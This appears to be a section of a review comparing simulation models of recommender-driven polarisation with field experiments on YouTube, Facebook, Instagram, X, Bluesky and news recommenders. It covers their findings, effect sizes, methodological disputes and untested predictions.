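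These figures show much less segregation than the most segregated simulations. When agents in the triple-filter model can replace their friends, they end up with friends whose attitudes are almost identical to their own. In the simulation with 500 language-model personas, about 92% of follows were between personas in the same political camp. Real users' contacts include relatives, colleagues and sports pages, and few models give agents a non-political reason to stay in touch.

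### Removing the user instead of the recommender

Outside researchers can't switch off YouTube's recommender as they could in a simulation. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, instead replaced human users with automated accounts. They took 120-video viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and had the accounts replay them on the live site.

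Four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then continued with the videos the real person had gone on to watch. The others followed the recommender by a fixed rule: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored the partisanship of each video's channel and calculated

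preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means that the person watched more partisan material than the recommender alone would have supplied.

The experiment covered 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels, although such viewers make up only about 1% of the full sample. The gap was positive under all three rules. Its baseline in the fitted model was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation of the videos' scores is 0.08. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. For typical centrist viewers, the bots differed little. YouTube's recommendations therefore moderated the viewing of the most partisan users and had little effect on everyone else's.

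In a second test, bots trained on far-right histories switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage 90 videos later. Simulated recommenders that retrain on their own output can keep a user in a narrow range of content long after chance put them there, but YouTube's sidebar changed quickly when the viewing did.

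However, "preference" here includes more than the user's own taste. Suppose a homepage recommendation introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2020, and the person now visits it every day. The bots would count those visits as preference, although the recommender started the habit. The experiment therefore shows how YouTube's recommender responds to a given history, but not what the person would have watched without the recommender. The study also covers only the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

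### Feeds and attitudes in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta ran the largest experiments on live platforms, using Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American presidential election. They measured political attitudes, including opinions on issues and affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party and warmth towards one's own. Most simulations calculate the distance between opinions, which is different from affective polarisation.

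Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms they saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Affective polarisation, disagreement over issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

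In an experiment with 23,377 participants, Nyhan and colleagues kept the ranking but moved like-minded sources lower in it for a treatment group, also for three months.

| Source of content seen | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

None of the eight main measures of attitude changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles. People in the treatment group were more likely to react to like-minded posts when they saw them, so the change in the feed had not weakened their selective exposure.

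By a rough calculation, this contradicts models in which agents average everything they see. Suppose that like-minded sources are at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, neutral ones at 0 and opposing ones at −0.5, and that each agent's attitude is the average of what it saw, as in the triple-filter model but with nothing rejected. The control group's mix then gives an attitude of 0.165 and the treatment group's gives 0.04, which is three quarters of the way from the control value to the centre. No shift of that size occurred. An agent at 0.5 that rejects everything more than about 0.3 away would not have moved at all, because it would have ignored the additional neutral and opposing material.

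The result is therefore consistent with closed-minded agents, but also with open-minded people who get little of their political news from Facebook. If Facebook supplied a tenth of their political information and the rest stayed the same, each camp would move only 7.5% of the way to the centre. With two equal camps, that is a shift of 0.075 standard deviations, which is too small for the experiment to rule out. Nyhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that only 6.9% of the content in the median user's feed was political.

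### The dispute over the comparison group

Facebook changed its default ranking during the experiments, adding emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of misinformation. The comparison group used this default feed. In a 2024 letter in *Science*, Bagchi and co-workers argued that the measures had made the default feed look less harmful than it normally was. They estimated that the share of views going to misinformation had fallen by about a quarter.

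The objection is strongest for the chronological experiment. If the usual ranking made people four points more hostile than a chronological feed would, but the emergency ranking made them only one point more hostile, the experiment would measure an effect of one point instead of four. That result can be correct for the weeks in which the experiment ran, but it may not apply to the ranking used before or after.

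The objection matters less for the like-minded experiment, which tested a specific change in what people saw, and the control group's exposure to like-minded sources stayed close to 53.7% throughout. The emergency measures could still have made like-minded posts less harmful on average, for instance by removing the most inflammatory ones from both groups' feeds.

The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* separately argues that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to the national increase in affective polarisation, though other evidence gives reason to doubt that it did. The experiments found effects below 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks, compared with a national increase of 1.1 standard deviations. If social media had caused a tenth of that increase, spread evenly over ten years, six weeks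 would account for about 0.0014 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of 0.03.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers who build their own platform control the recommender completely. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 participants watched for an average of 23 minutes.

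In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. With the slanted recommender, conservatives chose conservative videos about 12 percentage points more often than with the balanced one, and liberals chose liberal videos about 6 points more often.

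Random clicking would produce a difference of about 12 points between the two recommenders. With the slanted recommender, a random clicker's second video matches the first with a probability of 75%. The probability falls to 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% for the next three videos, because one click on a video from the other side reverses the slant. The average is 61.7%, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender. People in every group also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance, which is modest selective exposure.

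The slanted recommender barely changed attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 in one of the three experiments, and almost all other effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that became more extreme, to imitate a "rabbit hole". Their attitudes changed no more than those of people whose videos stayed equally extreme.

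The triple-filter model also predicts almost no change from so short a session. If an agent in the middle of the scale remembers twenty items, and the videos of the two sides lie 0.2 to its left and right, then swapping one video for one from the other side shifts its average by 0.4/20 = 0.02 on the model's scale, or 0.01 on the scale Liu and colleagues used. The slanted recommender changes about half a video per session, so the expected difference is 0.005, below the 0.02 to 0.04 that the experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out effects of months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

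### When a slanted recommender did polarise

*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) tested working news recommenders with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. The software chose articles according to each user's political orientation and interests. In both countries, a recommender biased towards users' own politics increased ideological polarisation among moderates. It did not increase affective polarisation. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

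The German results also give limited support to the disputed idea of repulsive influence. Compared with a random selection of news, a politically balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views. Balanced news would have this effect in a model that combines attraction to nearby opinions with repulsion from distant ones, since an extreme user is further from the average article. Most simulations give every agent the same threshold for repulsion, so they can produce this pattern from distance alone. The support is limited because the pattern did not appear in the American data, and because hostility towards a party isn't the same as distance from its opinions.

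### Hostile posts on X

In most models, each post has a position but no tone. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that tone matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or disregard for democratic rules. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

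The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. During the last seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, while another group saw extra hostile posts from its own political side. Each group had its own control group.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 |
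| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 |

Both effects are statistically significant, but their margins of error reach almost to zero. Participants' anger and sadness while scrolling also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, but these emotional effects had gone by the final survey. Adding a quarter more hostile material appears to have done as much harm as removing nearly all of it did good. If a larger study found the same, it would support the suspicion of Nyhan and colleagues that increasing exposure to like-minded content might have a larger effect than reducing it. They had only reduced it, for ethical reasons.

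Models in which like-minded contact reinforces opinions come closest to the result for added posts, because those posts came from participants' own side. But these models can't explain why like-minded posts without hostility had so little effect on Facebook. Language-model agents do respond to tone. In the October 2026 simulation, a sentence dismissing opponents halved the share of agents who moved towards an opposing author. Piccardi and colleagues provide evidence that people also react to hostility, though they measured feelings towards a party, while the simulation measured opinions on an issue.

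Northwestern University (2026) reports a related experiment on Bluesky, where users can choose their own feed algorithm. William Brady and co-workers gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed ranked by engagement amplified hostile, moralising and political content, and made it harder for users to judge what others on the platform considered normal. A chronological feed and a feed that turned down the most extreme accounts did both to a lesser extent. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* notes that the last feed only reduced the weight of users whom engagement ranking usually amplifies, and did not select a diverse range of views. Models in which all agents post equally often leave out this group of users.

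### Why switching off is not the reverse of switching on

A simulated counterfactual run can start without a recommender, but most experiments start with users who have had one for years. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 users who finished had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

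The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the platform | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on made users' attitudes more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them more liberal. Users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their feed even if they returned to chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two groups' chronological feeds, including feeds that users could have seen but didn't. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of users who had switched the algorithm on.

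This supports a prediction from the simulations that networks keep much of their earlier structure after conditions change. In the timing experiment by Koley and Digrajkar, links that users formed early persisted after such a change. Chavalarias and colleagues found that a simulated switch to a chronological feed hardly altered the division of a network that a recommender had already helped to shape. This persistence may also explain the null result of Guess and colleagues, whose participants had used Facebook's algorithm before the researchers turned it off.

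The explanation isn't certain, because the people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the two groups in age, education and other recorded traits, and the result held, but they could not adjust for personality. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are less precise than those of switching it off.

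The experiment gives less support to the idea that algorithms isolate people with their own side. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feed and 9.3% in their algorithmic feed, so the algorithm showed them more of the other side. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. X's algorithm therefore moved both groups' feeds in a conservative direction. Araújo's three platform designs don't include this possibility, since they select for similarity, for controversy or for neither. However, in both groups the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side.

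### One person's feed or everyone's

All of these experiments left the rest of the platform unchanged. The 23,377 participants in the like-minded experiment were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly users in the United States, so nearly all of their friends had unchanged feeds. In a simulation, the recommender usually changes for every agent at once, and each agent's new posts then affect its neighbours.

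A simple formula shows how far apart the two effects can be. Suppose a new ranking changes a user's attitude directly by an amount *d*, and each user also takes on a share *s* of the average change among their friends. If only one user gets the new ranking, the effect is *d*. If everyone does, it is

platform-wide effect = d / (1 − s)

When *s* is 0.5, the platform-wide effect is twice the individual one, and when *s* is 0.8, it is five times as large.

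In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these experiments and say that it can't measure such effects. For up to six months around the 2024 election, their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used one of five algorithms that promoted constructive posts, reduced toxic ones, added news or showed political posts likely to interest both parties. On average, the algorithms lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of that index, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other, fell by about 1.5 degrees. The two most effective algorithms lowered the index by 0.042 and 0.044.

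With *s* at 0.5, the average effect would double to 0.054, which is still small. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because less polarised users share less polarising content. They also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

A ranking can even have opposite effects when applied to one user and when applied to everyone. In Törnberg's model of online groups, a filter that favours like-minded contacts narrows what a single agent sees, but when every agent has the filter, it keeps the groups from sorting themselves. No experiment discussed here could detect such a reversal, because none changed the feed of a whole community.

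### What people post in response

Ranking also affects the people who write posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers concentrate on whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs and overlook how ranking changes the supply of posts. Ranking gives some posts more attention, so people learn what spreads and write more of it, which over time changes the selection available to everyone. On this view, ranking could do serious long-term harm even if experiments find only weak short-term persuasion.

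An experiment on individuals can't measure this harm because both groups draw on the same stock of content. If ranking has already led publishers to write angrier headlines, the chronological group sees them too, so comparing the groups misses that change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation of YouTube has the same limitation because it started from a fixed collection of videos.

Clementson's commentary argues for the effect but does not measure its size. The leaked Facebook documents about publishers turning to outrage after 2018 are consistent with this argument, but they cover one change at one company. The argument could also apply to beneficial changes. If a ranking rewarded constructive posts, authors might write more of them, and Stray and colleagues expect this to add to the effect they measured.

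Researchers could test these claims by changing the feeds of entire communities, for example everyone in some forums and no one in others. They could also randomly vary how much attention authors receive and record what those authors write next. Simulations with adaptive creators could indicate how long such an experiment would need to run.

### Which predictions hold up

| Prediction from the models | Evidence from real platforms | Status |
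|---|---|---|
| People narrow their information without a recommender | Friends' posts on Facebook are one-sided before ranking, and viewers choose their own side more often than chance | Supported |
| Recommenders add to the narrowing | Slightly on Facebook in 2015, not on YouTube after 2019, and on X only for some content | Mixed |
| A recommender's effects outlast it, through the network | Users who switched on X's algorithm followed new accounts and kept them | Supported on one platform |
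| People end up in groups with almost no outside contact | About a fifth of Facebook users get over three quarters of their content from like-minded sources | Contradicted as a description of most users |
| More varied exposure quickly brings opinions together | No detectable change after three months on Facebook | Contradicted for open-minded agents with short memories |
| Contact with opponents drives people apart | Balanced news increased hostility among extreme users in Germany, but not detectably in the United States | Weak support |
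| Friend-of-a-friend recommendations split networks into small groups | None of these experiments varied a link recommender | Untested |
| Authors and users adapt to each other through the ranking | None of these experiments changed a whole platform | Untested |

Some of the largest simulated effects have not been tested, including those of link recommenders. These act over months or years, as users accept one suggested contact after another, and a browser extension that reorders posts does not change a user's contacts. The experiment on X is the closest to a test because it measured whom users followed after seven weeks. But its algorithm recommended posts rather than contacts, and users decided for themselves whether to follow the people who wrote them.
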